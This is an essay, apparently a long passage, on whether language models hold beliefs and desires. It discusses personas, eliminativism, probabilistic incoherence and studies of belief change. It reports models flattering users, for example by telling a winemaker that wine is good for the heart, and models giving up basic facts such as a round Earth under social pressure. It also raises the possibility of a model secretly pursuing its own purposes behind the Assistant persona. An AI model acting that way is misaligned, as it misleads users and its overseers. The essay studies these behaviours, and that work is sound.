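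| Candidate | What it believes about wine and the heart |
|---|---|
| The weights | No single answer, only a lasting tendency to say no to most people and yes to winemakers |
| A running copy | Both answers, if it handles the two conversations at once |
| A conversation | The first believes that wine is not good for the heart, and the second believes that it is |
| A persona within one conversation | The same as the conversation, as long as the persona lasts |
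| A persona across conversations | Both answers |

If each conversation is a separate subject, nobody has contradicted themselves or changed their mind. Two subjects disagree, like the two advisers on the helpline. But the observer can then predict what a third user will hear only by assuming that the third conversation has something in common with the first two. What they share has to be the weights or a recurring persona, so predicting from one conversation to the next still requires a longer-lasting subject.

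Beckmann and Butlin consider a similar contradiction between two conversations with the same persona, and find it less worrying than it looks. People hold different beliefs at different times because they have had different experiences, and the persona does so in different branches of its activity. The comparison is imperfect, because a person's new belief normally replaces the old one, whereas both of the persona's beliefs are current. Alternatively, the persona could have only one belief. If the vineyard owner had asked for an advertisement, the Assistant might have been playing a salesman while still believing that wine is not good for the heart. The owner could check by asking whether he should drink more wine himself.

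### Attributions that depend on context

People sometimes hold contradictory beliefs too, as Jay did about the date of the party. The philosopher David Lewis, in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), recalls that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He didn't notice the contradiction because he never used all three beliefs at once. Lewis concludes that his beliefs were divided into fragments, and that different fragments guided what he did in different situations. When he put the fragments together, he changed his beliefs and decided that the street and the railway both ran from north-east to south-west.

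Many people who can spell "dreamt" are stuck when asked for an English word that ends in "mt". The information is available to them for spelling the word but not for solving the puzzle. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, in "Fragmentation and Information Access" (2021), propose describing such a person with a table that lists what information is available for which purpose.

We can describe the model that answered the question about wine in the same way. It treats wine as good for the heart in contexts where the user has said that he makes or sells wine, but not in other contexts. A conditional attribution of this form, "in contexts of kind C, it treats p as true", remains correct when the answer changes. It can therefore apply to the weights, because the tendency lasts as long as they do. Unlike Lewis's fragments, though, the two conversations will never come together unless someone copies text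 from one into the other. If the first user pasted in the answer the vineyard owner received, she could see which answer the model kept.

Preferences can depend on context too. In the usual theory of rational choice, an agent values an outcome the same amount in every context. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, holds that the values of people, and perhaps of trained AI systems, are influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study by Gilg and colleagues that found a pattern in a model's activations that tracks how much the model prefers a task. With the default assistant, the pattern was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but with a malicious persona it was strong for phishing. To predict what such an agent will do over a long period, an observer also has to predict its contexts,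 because the agent may begin a plan in one context and abandon it in another.

One argument that trained agents will have preferences that vary with context relies on counting. There are six ways to rank three drinks, so an agent that can have a different ranking in each of ten contexts has about 60 million possible combinations, and only six of them keep the same ranking throughout. But training does not pick combinations at random, so the count is weak evidence of which preferences it will produce. A preference that seems to depend on context may also serve a stable one, as when someone wants an umbrella only when it rains because they always want to stay dry.

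Conditional attribution has a problem because conditions can combine in so many ways. Suppose an observer describes each conversation by ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user sounds worried, which gives 1,024 kinds of context. If all kinds are equally common, an observer who has recorded 1,000 conversations will have no precedent for about 38 per cent of new ones, and only one precedent for another 37 per cent. With enough conditions, every conversation is the only one of its kind, and the table only lists the answers already recorded.

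As with changes of preference, the observer needs to name the conditions in advance. For example, if the model agrees with anyone who has a financial interest in the answer, it should tell a chocolate maker that chocolate is good for the heart. Congdon objects that a single instruction to play a villain can invert a model's quasi-beliefs, which makes the concept of quasi-belief less useful. The inversion doesn't prevent the observer from predicting what the model will say if the observer has read the instruction. But the observer could call what the villain says a belief only if the villain also acted on it.

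### Personas that drift

Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which Christina Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 characters. The characters differed most in how closely they resembled the default assistant. The researchers then monitored a conversation in which the user kept bringing up one model's own experience. The model's activations moved steadily away from those of the assistant, and it began to produce claims that it was conscious. When the researchers limited how far the activations could move, the claims stopped. Chalmers has received hundreds of emails about characters of this kind, which he calls "Aura".

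A defender of personas can say that the assistant's beliefs did not change, because Aura is a different subject. This defence needs a way to identify a persona that doesn't rely on the attitude in question. Otherwise, we could protect any attribution by announcing a new subject whenever an answer changes, just as the observer protected Nadia's preferences by changing them to suit each drink. Beckmann and Butlin suggest looking for regions of activations that a model tends to enter and resists leaving. They find partial evidence for three, which correspond to the assistant, a malicious persona and Aura. The evidence that characters can be mapped this way comes from one study of fairly small models.

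Their preliminary experiment suggests that a persona can sustain itself. They asked a model that had become Aura who it was, and it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. They then shifted the stored activations from its earlier replies towards the assistant persona, without changing the text. After that, it called itself a language model every time.

Aura can also use whatever the user told the assistant. Beckmann and Butlin compare the change with the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his brain, but who kept his memories. Most people would say Gage was the same person afterwards. If Aura is someone new, she comes into existence with someone else's memories. An observer can make predictions without settling this, by relying more on the conversation history for what Aura knows about the user and more on the persona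 for what she will want.

Some attitudes change too fast to be explained by attributing them to any of these subjects. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. The weights, the conversation and apparently the persona were the same throughout. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray an Assistant that knows arithmetic but also tends to answer no to simple questions of this kind, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. If so, the Assistant had no coherent belief to attribute at that point.

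### Whether there is a player

An actor who plays a king intends to be convincing and knows he is on a stage. If a language model plays a character, it may likewise seem that there must be a player with attitudes of its own, and that we should look for the player's attitudes.

Keeling and Street explore this with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. We can predict the game just as well by attributing beliefs and desires only to Roberta and Callum as by attributing them to all four. Roberta and Callum want to keep the game going and have beliefs about their characters. Their beliefs and desires also help us predict what happens when Roberta does something so out of character that Callum stops to discuss the rules. Keeling and Street conclude that the Queen and the Bard have no minds of their own.

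Keeling and Street reach the opposite conclusion about the characters in chatbots, because they doubt that there is a player. Several models may contribute to one character, and early evidence suggests that outside of dialogues, even a model trained as an assistant produces text that makes little psychological sense. The character is also more than something the user imagines, because two users who disagree about whether a chatbot would refuse a request can make the request and find out. In the film *Cast Away*, by contrast, a castaway imagines that his volleyball, Wilson, is a friend, and nothing could correct a prediction about what Wilson thinks. This is a reasonable case for attributing attitudes to the character if interpretivism is true, but they do not try to prove interpretivism.

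The assistant that plays Voldemort and refuses harmful requests seems to be a player, since its own values explain the refusal. But it doesn't follow that something else is playing the assistant. A person's brain produces her character without intending to, and a model's weights might produce the assistant in the same way. Marks and colleagues compare such a model to an operating system that runs a simulation, and contrast this with the possibility that the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. They are unsure how completely the Assistant's traits explain what a model does. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary of the same work, adds the worry that longer and more intensive training may make future models less like personas. If a model did have its own purposes, predictions based on the Assistant's attitudes could succeed for a long time and then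 fail when the model could achieve those purposes only by doing something the Assistant would not do.

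## The view that other explanations should replace talk of attitudes

If a woman with a high fever changes her mind every few minutes about where she is and who is in the room, her doctor explains what she says by the fever rather than by her beliefs. Some philosophers think we should explain the behavior of all rapidly changing agents without appealing to their attitudes, and a few would do the same for everyone. Eliminativists hold that there are no beliefs or desires, so attributing them is always a mistake. A more cautious proposal is to keep talking of beliefs and desires, but only where doing so predicts behavior better than the alternatives.

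### Eliminative materialism

Paul Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) argues that folk psychology is a radically false theory, and that neuroscience will eventually displace it rather than explain what beliefs and desires are made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* traces the idea to Wilfrid Sellars, who suggested in 1956 that we understand our own minds through a theory we inherit from our culture. Sellars thought the theory was correct, but Paul Feyerabend argued in 1963 that it might be badly wrong. Churchland objects that folk psychology cannot explain sleep, learning or mental illness, has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and fits poorly with the rest of science. These objections don't depend on how fast attitudes change. If Churchland is right, someone who seems to have wanted to be a doctor for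 forty years has no such desire, and neither does Jay have a desire about the party when he wavers.

A theory can be false even though the things it describes exist. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) point out in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that astronomers before Copernicus were very wrong about the planets, which nevertheless existed. Scientists also once took heat to be an elastic fluid called caloric, which does not exist. The two cases differ in whether the better theory contains anything similar enough to the old entity for us to identify the two. Moving molecules are too unlike an elastic fluid for us to identify them with caloric. Ramsey and colleagues admit that deciding how much similarity is enough is a judgement call.

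*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* notes that arguments for eliminativism also presuppose that folk psychology is a theory. If McGeer is right that folk psychology is also a way of holding people to what they say, better neuroscience could not simply replace it, any more than a good theory of why people break promises could replace promising.

### Beliefs that share the same connections

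Ramsey and colleagues argue that folk psychology is true only if attitudes are separate states inside us, each with its own content, that can produce behaviour on one occasion and have no effect on another. They call this assumption propositional modularity. Suppose that Alice went to her office, and that she wanted both to send some emails and to talk to her research assistant. Either desire would have been enough to take her there, but we assume that there is a fact about which one did. Similarly, we assume that Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

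They then trained a small network that seems to violate it. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It learned to classify 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as true or false. It also correctly classified "Cats have legs", which it had not been trained on. It stored all of this in the same few dozen connections, many of which contributed to every answer, and each connection helped to store many sentences. Network B learned the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". It differed from Network A throughout, and had no extra part that stood for the new sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no state of Network A is the belief that dogs have fur, and that if human memory works this way, people have no beliefs either.

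One objection is that each belief is a pattern of activity in the network. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and other sentences produce other values. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs usually last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but the network has only one pattern at a time and loses it when the next sentence arrives. This reply works for standing beliefs, but a pattern of activity could easily last as long as the belief of the woman who ducked. The network also has a lasting tendency to produce each pattern, but Ramsey and colleagues argue that these tendencies are not separate causes, because they all depend on the same connections.

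They concede that their argument would be in serious trouble if networks turned out to store propositions separately in some hidden way. Later work has shown how part of this is possible, because a network can spread two pieces of information over the same units and still keep them apart. Suppose that two units have the values 5 and 1. We can write this as

(5, 1) = 3 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1).

Both patterns involve both units. Later layers can still respond to the strength of one pattern regardless of the other. A researcher can also remove the second pattern without affecting the first, which leaves (3, 3).

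Templeton and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) finding millions of such patterns, called features, in the activations of a Claude model. One feature was active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in conversations about other things. The representation of "rabbit" that a model formed before writing its line about the carrot is similar evidence. So a separate state may have caused a particular act even though the same units are involved in every act.

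A feature for a concept is not yet a belief, however. "Jay is avoiding Sally" and "Sally is avoiding Jay" involve the same concepts, so a model that represents one of these propositions has to combine the concepts in the right way. Features in activations are also temporary, so they don't show that a model's weights store its standing beliefs separately. The finding that fine-tuning can implant a belief doesn't show this either, since Network B acquired a fact about fish without acquiring a separate part. The evidence therefore weakens Ramsey and colleagues' argument more for brief attitudes than for lasting ones.

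### What a language model does

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives a different reason for caution. In its example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. She then asks a chatbot and gets the same answer. Bob knows that Alice is asking, has some idea of what she wants to find out, and could check his answer on a map. The model inside the chatbot, by contrast, computes which words are likely to come next. To make it answer questions, the developers put a hidden introduction before Alice's question, so that the text looks like a script in which a knowledgeable assistant replies to a user.

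Shanahan allows that the model may in some sense know that "Burundi" tends to follow certain other words. But this is not the same as knowing where Burundi is, just as someone who knows that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" may know nothing about stars. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues similarly that if a model has any beliefs, they are about statistical correlations between tokens, and if it has any intentions, they are to predict tokens.

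It is hard to see why we should describe a language model only as predicting tokens. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) points out that an even stricter critic could say the model doesn't predict anything, because it only multiplies numbers. We call it a predictor because its training rewarded good predictions. If that justifies looking beyond the arithmetic, it may also justify asking what the model had to learn to predict well.

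Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that he did not mean that language models could never have beliefs, and that he wants to know when the word "belief" is appropriate. He thinks the word was originally used in situations like one where someone asks whether a pot is full of water, and another person walks over, looks inside and reports back. A chatbot that can only exchange text cannot do this. Shanahan thinks we need less caution about the word as systems gain cameras, web searches, the ability to run programs and, eventually, bodies. Many current models already have some of these, so his description of a simple chatbot no longer fits them.

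On this account, some rapid changes are evidence of belief. A model that reports that a file is empty, then opens it, finds a page of text and corrects itself has done much the same as the person who looked in the pot. A correction made only because the user sounded disappointed would not be evidence of this kind.

### Bets that are certain to lose

Simon Goldstein argues that the answers of a next-word predictor are bound to be incoherent. Following Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, suppose that Ann and Ben have entered a competition that at most one of them can win. We ask a model for a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if Ann wins. In a new conversation we ask about a bet on Ben, and in a third about a bet that pays if either of them wins. The model's probabilities for its possible answers reflect three views of the competition:

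| Weight the model gives the view | Ann wins | Ben wins | Ann or Ben wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the model always gives its most probable answer, it will price the bet on Ann at $30 and the bet on Ben at $40, as the view with the most weight implies. But it will price the bet that either of them wins at $30, because two views with a combined weight of 0.6 imply that figure. A bookmaker can then sell the model the two separate bets for $70 and buy the combined bet from it for $30. The model loses $40 whatever happens, because it receives $100 and pays out $100 if Ann or Ben wins, and nobody pays anything more if neither does.

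A person with the same doubts could take a weighted average of the three views. This gives prices of $21, $25 and $46, which add up. The model instead outputs the most likely answer to each question, and these answers can come from different views.

Choices can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model's answers about drinks reflect a weight of 0.4 on the ranking tea, coffee, cocoa, and 0.2 on each of three others: coffee, cocoa, tea; cocoa, tea, coffee; and cocoa, coffee, tea. Then the model will choose tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea, each with probability 0.6. These are Nadia's choices, and a single set of probabilities accounts for them all without any change of preference.

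Goldstein accepts that people are incoherent too. But we can usually describe a person as roughly rational, with random errors or specific biases that explain the exceptions. In his view, we don't need to describe a next-word predictor this way, because its token probabilities explain both its successes and its failures. If so, interpretivists have a reason to deny that it has beliefs and desires.

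His result assumes that the model's answers to different questions reflect a single set of views, and that the model is uncertain enough for the other views to outweigh the most likely one. It would not apply to a model that worked out the average and gave nearly all its probability to "$21". Goldstein thinks training makes such confidence less likely, because human writing contains varied answers and developers penalise extreme predictions. That makes incoherence likely in some models, but it does not justify the word "never". Developers also train many models to reason before they answer and reward them for correct results, which favours the right price over a typical one. Smolin and Wilder's finding that a single degree of belief predicts most of a strong model's answers also suggests that incoherence need not be widespread.

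The problem is also less serious within a conversation. If we ask all three questions in one conversation, the model's answers of $30 and $40 become part of its input, and it can then answer $70. Goldstein therefore allows that a single conversation might be a coherent agent even if the underlying model is not. He is less hopeful about finding coherent beliefs inside a model whose answers are incoherent. He argues that beliefs produce actions together with desires, while a model produces words according to how probable they are. But he grants that a network could in principle compute which answer would best serve some goal, and then make that answer the most probable.

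### Four explanations of one answer

In an earlier example, a model told a vineyard owner that a daily glass of wine was good for his heart, although it told another user the opposite. We could say that the model wants to please its users, or we could start instead from how the developer trained it, the mechanism that produced this answer, or how often it gives such answers. The details and figures here are invented.

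| Explanation | What it predicts | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude: the model wants to please its users | It will also praise a proud poet's bad poem, and give in to a programmer who wrongly disagrees with it | A minute's thought about the conversation |
| Design and training: people rated pleasing answers more highly, and the developer trained the model on the ratings | The tendency will appear in many conversations, and different ratings would weaken it | Training records, which outsiders seldom have |
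| Mechanism: a feature for the owner's interest in wine made "yes" more probable | Without that feature, the answer would have been "no" | Access to the weights, and skilled work on each answer |
| Statistics: 70 per cent of winemakers hear "yes", and 5 per cent of other users | Future winemakers and other users will hear "yes" about as often | Thousands of test conversations for each new version of the model |

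If the model's answers changed from one message to the next, the statistics would remain useful for predicting how often it would say yes. They do not require the tester to know what state it is in. The mechanism could explain why it said yes at a particular moment, but researchers would have to examine it again for the next answer. Knowledge of the training would help to explain why the model was so changeable, though not which answer this user would get. (Anyone with the weights could also run the model on the owner's question and read off the exact probability of "yes", but this only shows what the model does, not why.)

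Gathering statistics takes many tests when there are many kinds of situation. A tester needs about 1,000 conversations to estimate a percentage to within three points, so testing all 1,024 kinds of context in the earlier example would take about a million. The attitude explanation suggests grouping conversations by what the user would like to hear instead. If the grouping is right, a few thousand tests may be enough.

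The grouping also conveys that the model gave both answers for the same reason. Even complete accounts of the mechanism behind each answer might not reveal this, because a feature for wine has nothing to do with the poem. Researchers might discover a more general feature that was active in both cases and tracked what the user wanted to hear. But that feature would play much of the role of a desire to please, so finding it would be an odd reason to stop talking about desires.

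### Whether a mechanism rules out attitudes

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines arguments that facts about a model's mechanism or training make its attitudes superfluous. Such an argument has to show that the explanation without attitudes competes with the one that uses them, and that it is better.

Other explanations of behavior often do not compete with explanations that cite attitudes. We can explain why someone stayed at home by citing his neurons or his beliefs, and most people see no conflict. A critic who sees a conflict in the case of a language model has to say why the same reasoning would not eliminate the person's beliefs too. Training a model to predict words does not exclude reasoning, since the ability to reason helps in completing a sentence such as "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". Grzankowski and colleagues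 think that explanations can compete in other cases. For example, a model's training on human descriptions of conscious experiences may completely explain why it reports having them.

Even when explanations do compete, the simpler one is better only if it is equally informative. "It predicts the next token" would fit any answer the model gave about wine, so it has the same fault as an explanation that gives Nadia a new preference whenever she needs one. A more specific rival can do better. For example, if a model passes a test of whether it understands other people's false beliefs, a rival explanation is that it has learned to recognise the wording of such tests. This predicts that the model will fail when the wording changes, which an experiment can check. Goldstein's explanation can also be tested, because it predicts that circular choices will be more common between conversations than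 within one.

Grzankowski and colleagues warn against concluding too much from language models' failures. Many people answer "two" when someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the Ark was Noah's. Some early language models made the same mistake. People also judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs about probability. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may do so because it receives the word as three pieces rather than as individual letters. Goldstein could answer that the important question is how often such failures occur. He suggests measuring whether models are coherent as often as people are, which would make part of the dispute testable.

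These replies show that the case against attitudes is incomplete, but not that language models have attitudes. Grzankowski and colleagues propose that we may attribute beliefs to a model in a thin sense if it has internal states that represent propositions and cause behaviour as beliefs do. Such states are close to what Ramsey and colleagues could not find in Network A. Whether a language model has beliefs in this sense therefore depends partly on how its features combine and what they cause.

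### Confining attitude talk

An eliminativist can still find attitude talk useful, just as astronomers still look up the time of sunrise. She can predict a model's answers well by saying that it wants to please its users, while denying that such a desire caused any of them. Someone who only wants to limit attitude talk leaves the question of causes open, and asks in each case whether attitudes predict better than the alternatives for the same effort. Shanahan thinks it is harmless to say that a phone "thinks we're in the car park", because nobody takes the remark seriously enough to reason with the phone. People may well take such remarks about a chatbot seriously, so they have more need to check them.

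They could do so by writing down what each explanation predicts before a new set of conversations, then comparing the predictions with what happens. Attitudes might best predict the model's next reply to the vineyard owner, while statistics might best predict how many winemakers will hear "yes" next month. The answer can also change over time. The doctor has good reason to ignore what his patient seems to believe tonight and to ask her what she thinks once the fever has gone.

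## How much language models change their stated beliefs, in conversation and in training

A model may say early in a conversation that a daily glass of wine is bad for the heart, and ten messages later that it is good. It may have read a report of a new trial in between, the user may have complained about the first answer, or the software may have drawn a less probable answer the second time. Applying any of the four views requires knowing which of these happened. If the model responded to the trial, it did what we expect of a believer, however briefly it held its first opinion. If it gave way to the complaint, its first answer lacked the resilience that the stability view requires. If the difference was due to chance, the model had not changed, and how often it gives each answer describes it better than either answer does.

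Chance alone can produce a lot of apparent change. If a model gives its usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability p each time, two of its answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 18 per cent when p is 0.9, 32 per cent when p is 0.8, and at most 50 per cent, when p is 0.5. Researchers who compare one answer before a conversation with one answer after it therefore need to measure this variation. Alternatively, they can take the model's most probable answer every time, or record the probabilities themselves.

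### Debates, books and web searches

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues asked models for their opinions, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked again. In the debates, two models that disagreed about a question argued about it for ten rounds. Half of the 60 questions were about how to respond to a potentially harmful request, and half were moral dilemmas, such as whether a city should let street artists use loudspeakers and projectors when a backlog has delayed their permits. GPT-5 changed its answer in 54.7 per cent of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B in about a quarter. The researchers had picked questions on which models disagreed, so GPT-5 would probably change its answers less often on ordinary questions.

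Their main results do not include a control in which the models answered twice without a debate in between. A model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would change about a quarter of its answers by chance, so the figures for Claude and GPT-OSS could be mostly noise. GPT-5's figure is harder to explain by chance, because the model would have had to answer almost every question as if tossing a coin. When the researchers told the other model to persuade GPT-5 with facts and data, the figure rose to 72.7 per cent, more than chance can explain.

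Some of these changes may have been reasonable, since the dilemmas have no agreed answers and the other side may have had the better argument. But the researchers also tried other kinds of persuasion, including "elite cues", which are mentions of respected people who share the view. An agent that changes its mind only for good reasons should usually respond much more to facts than to elite cues. Claude changed 27.2 per cent of its answers in response to facts and 15.1 per cent in response to elite cues. For GPT-5 the figures were 72.7 and 64.4 per cent, and DeepSeek changed slightly more often in response to elite cues than to facts. So GPT-5 and DeepSeek seem to have yielded to almost any kind of persuasion. Even the facts may have been poor reasons to change, since the persuading model supplied them and could have made them up.

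In the other tasks, six models answered 51 political survey questions before and after they read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing, such as *The Conservative Mind* or *Development as Freedom*. In a separate condition, they researched the same works on the web and wrote a report. This condition gives a rough check on chance, although the researchers did not design it to do so. Random variation should affect the answers after both tasks, so unless a long text makes a model's answers more erratic, chance should cause no more changes after reading than the total number after research. The table shows the percentage of answers and of actions that changed.

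| Model | Answers, after reading | Answers, after research | Actions, after reading | Actions, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

By this standard, chance explains at most about an eighth of the changes in GPT-5's answers after reading and at most about two fifths of those in Grok 4's. But most models changed their actions about as often after research as after reading, so either the two tasks had similar effects or much of the change in actions was random.

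Blanking out the sentences most relevant to a question had no consistent effect on how much Grok 4 or DeepSeek changed their stated beliefs after reading the books, even when the researchers removed 200 sentences. If the models had been weighing evidence, their beliefs should have changed less with those sentences removed. Reading only the relevant sentences did not reproduce the full effect either. Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's general framing matters more than what it says about the topic, but they acknowledge that their method, which picks out sentences similar in meaning to the topic, may miss some relevant ones.

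To observe actions, the researchers gave the models simulated tools and a job to do. In one task, the model worked at a border checkpoint and had to approve or refuse a traveller who had no documents. When it refused, another model counted the refusal as support for stricter immigration controls, though an official who wanted looser controls might also refuse someone without papers. For the moral dilemmas, a model could simply say what it would do, for example as the city official in charge.

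The researchers say in their summary that changes in behaviour align with changes in stated belief, but their figures show only that both occur. In the debates, GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its answers and 40.6 per cent of its actions. Since these add up to less than 100, the two kinds of change could have occurred on entirely different questions. Claude changed its actions more often than its answers, 40.0 against 24.9 per cent. In persuasion, most of both models' changes of answer came in the first few rounds, but they continued to change their actions as the conversation went on. Someone who thinks a brief attitude is still an attitude would want to see answers and actions change together on the same question, and these totals cannot show whether they did.

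### Pressure to give up basic facts

Most people cannot answer a sceptic who asks how they know they have hands, but they still believe they do. Wittgenstein thought we have to take some certainties of this kind for granted in order to doubt anything else. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for similar commitments in 16 models, eight from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. They tried to talk each model out of five claims: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4.

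The researchers offered no evidence against any of these claims. Some of their messages appealed to friendship and asked the model to trust the user over the anonymous texts it had learned from. Others argued that a model only repeats its training data and has no way to check it. Later messages used the model's concessions against it or accused it of avoiding the question. The researchers counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or suspended judgement about the true one, but not if it presented its answer as hypothetical.

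Every model changed its stated beliefs at some point. Models from 2025 typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship and trust were enough to persuade them. Some newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rejected these appeals and changed their stated beliefs only after longer arguments about whether they could know anything at all.

Chance is unlikely to explain why a model begins by calling a claim absolutely incorrect and ends by accepting it, especially as the researchers set the software to minimise randomness. But we can't tell from the study how often models give way, because the researchers held five conversations for each model and claim and recorded a failure if the model gave way in any of them. A model with a 10 per cent chance of giving way in each conversation would fail this test 41 per cent of the time. The procedure is also unclear, since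 the conversation stops as soon as the model gives way in one description but continues for all 20 messages in another.

Suspending judgement is not obviously a mistake, either. Someone who accepts that all her beliefs rest on sources she cannot check may have a reason to suspend judgement about the shape of the Earth, at least temporarily. But she has no reason to say that it is flat just because a friend asks her to. The main results combine suspending judgement with endorsing the false claim, so we cannot tell how many of the failures were of the second, worse kind.

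Some models may also have been playing along. DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote "The Earth is flat" after the user asked it to be vulnerable and take a risk. GPT-4o described a sun that circles above us like a lamp across a ceiling. Sokol and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out unannounced pretence. A tester could check for it by asking the same model, in the same conversation, how long it takes to fly from Sydney to Santiago, and seeing whether the answer assumes a flat or a round Earth.

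These results are evidence against attributing highly resilient beliefs to the models, but they do not show that the models had no stable beliefs. A belief that gives way after several messages designed to defeat it is much more stable than one that would disappear at the next question, whatever that question was. The researchers did not compare these beliefs with less important ones, which might have given way sooner, or compare the models with people in the same conversations.

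The later models' greater resistance may come from training. According to Sokol and colleagues, OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and Anthropic describes training Claude Opus 4.7 on examples in which users push back. But GPT-5 changed its answers more often than any other model in Geng and colleagues' debates, so such training does not necessarily protect a model against every form of persuasion. None of the conversation experiments described here includes a model more recent than February 2026, and the figures for current models may be quite different.

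### Lists of invented places

Models can also withdraw answers that nobody has challenged. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither. They then asked again with a list of 100 other statements before the question. Some lists contained statements from well-known fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others described places the researchers had made up, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates.

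After the lists of made-up places, the typical model stopped accepting about half of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before. After the lists from fiction, it stopped accepting 17 to 27 per cent. For definitions of words, the figures were 49 to 67 per cent with made-up words and 29 to 34 per cent with words from fiction. The difference was smaller for statements about medicines. The researchers always took the model's most probable answer, so random sampling cannot explain the changes. They also used lists of true statements about other subjects to control for the effect of adding text of any kind.

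Reading that Norminsk is in Jamoates is no reason to doubt that Surat is in India. However, after 100 sentences about places that do not exist, a model might reasonably assume the next sentence is also about an invented world, and "neither true nor false" could then be a sensible answer. This might also explain why fiction had less effect, since a model that recognises Bikini Bottom can separate the cartoon from real geography. Dies and colleagues count both "false" and "neither" as withdrawing a belief, so we cannot tell how often a model merely interpreted the question differently.

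Models were more likely to withdraw answers about obscure words, technical terms and ambiguous names. One example is the statement that Lima is in the United States, which is true of the city in Ohio but not of the capital of Peru. An observer who knew in advance which beliefs were likely to change could rely more on the rest.

### A measure of resilience

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turn Leitgeb's theory into a measure of this kind. Instead of requiring a belief to remain probable given everything that the agent does not rule out, they ask what share of those things it survives, and call this share the belief's graded stability:

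γ(P) = (number of statements x in X for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements in X).

Here X contains every statement that the model does not disbelieve, apart from P itself. Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the threshold for belief. If X contains 1,000 statements and Pr(P | x) stays above t for 880 of them, P's score is 0.88. The researchers give the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is less resilient, although a single question about each city would not reveal this.

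To estimate these quantities, the researchers trained probes on the models' activations to classify statements as true, false or neither. A model counts as believing a statement if the probe gives "true" the highest probability. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the model believes. It can be as low as a third, because there are three options. For Pr(P | x), the researchers had the model process a sentence of the form "Given x, P" and used a second probe to estimate the probability that this sentence was true. They trained that probe to treat the sentence as neither true nor false if x is false, and otherwise to give it the same status as P.

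The researchers do not rescale the estimate to leave out the "neither" cases, so it is not quite an ordinary conditional probability. If a model's estimates were perfectly consistent under the researchers' logic, learning x could lower the estimate for P but never raise it, and the belief that sets the threshold would always score zero. The actual estimates are almost never perfectly consistent, though making a typical pair of statements consistent requires an adjustment of only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points per probability, depending on the subject. We should still expect a belief's score to depend partly on its initial probability.

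Dies and colleagues tested 12 open models from four families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and found that a belief's own probability typically explained 39 to 47 per cent of the variation in its resilience score. Some of the remaining variation was systematic, because in 99 per cent of the pairs of models, statements that were more resilient in one model than their probability suggested tended to be so in the other too. These correlations were modest, with medians between 0.23 and 0.31, and they might reflect something about the statements or the probes rather than how each model's beliefs fit together.

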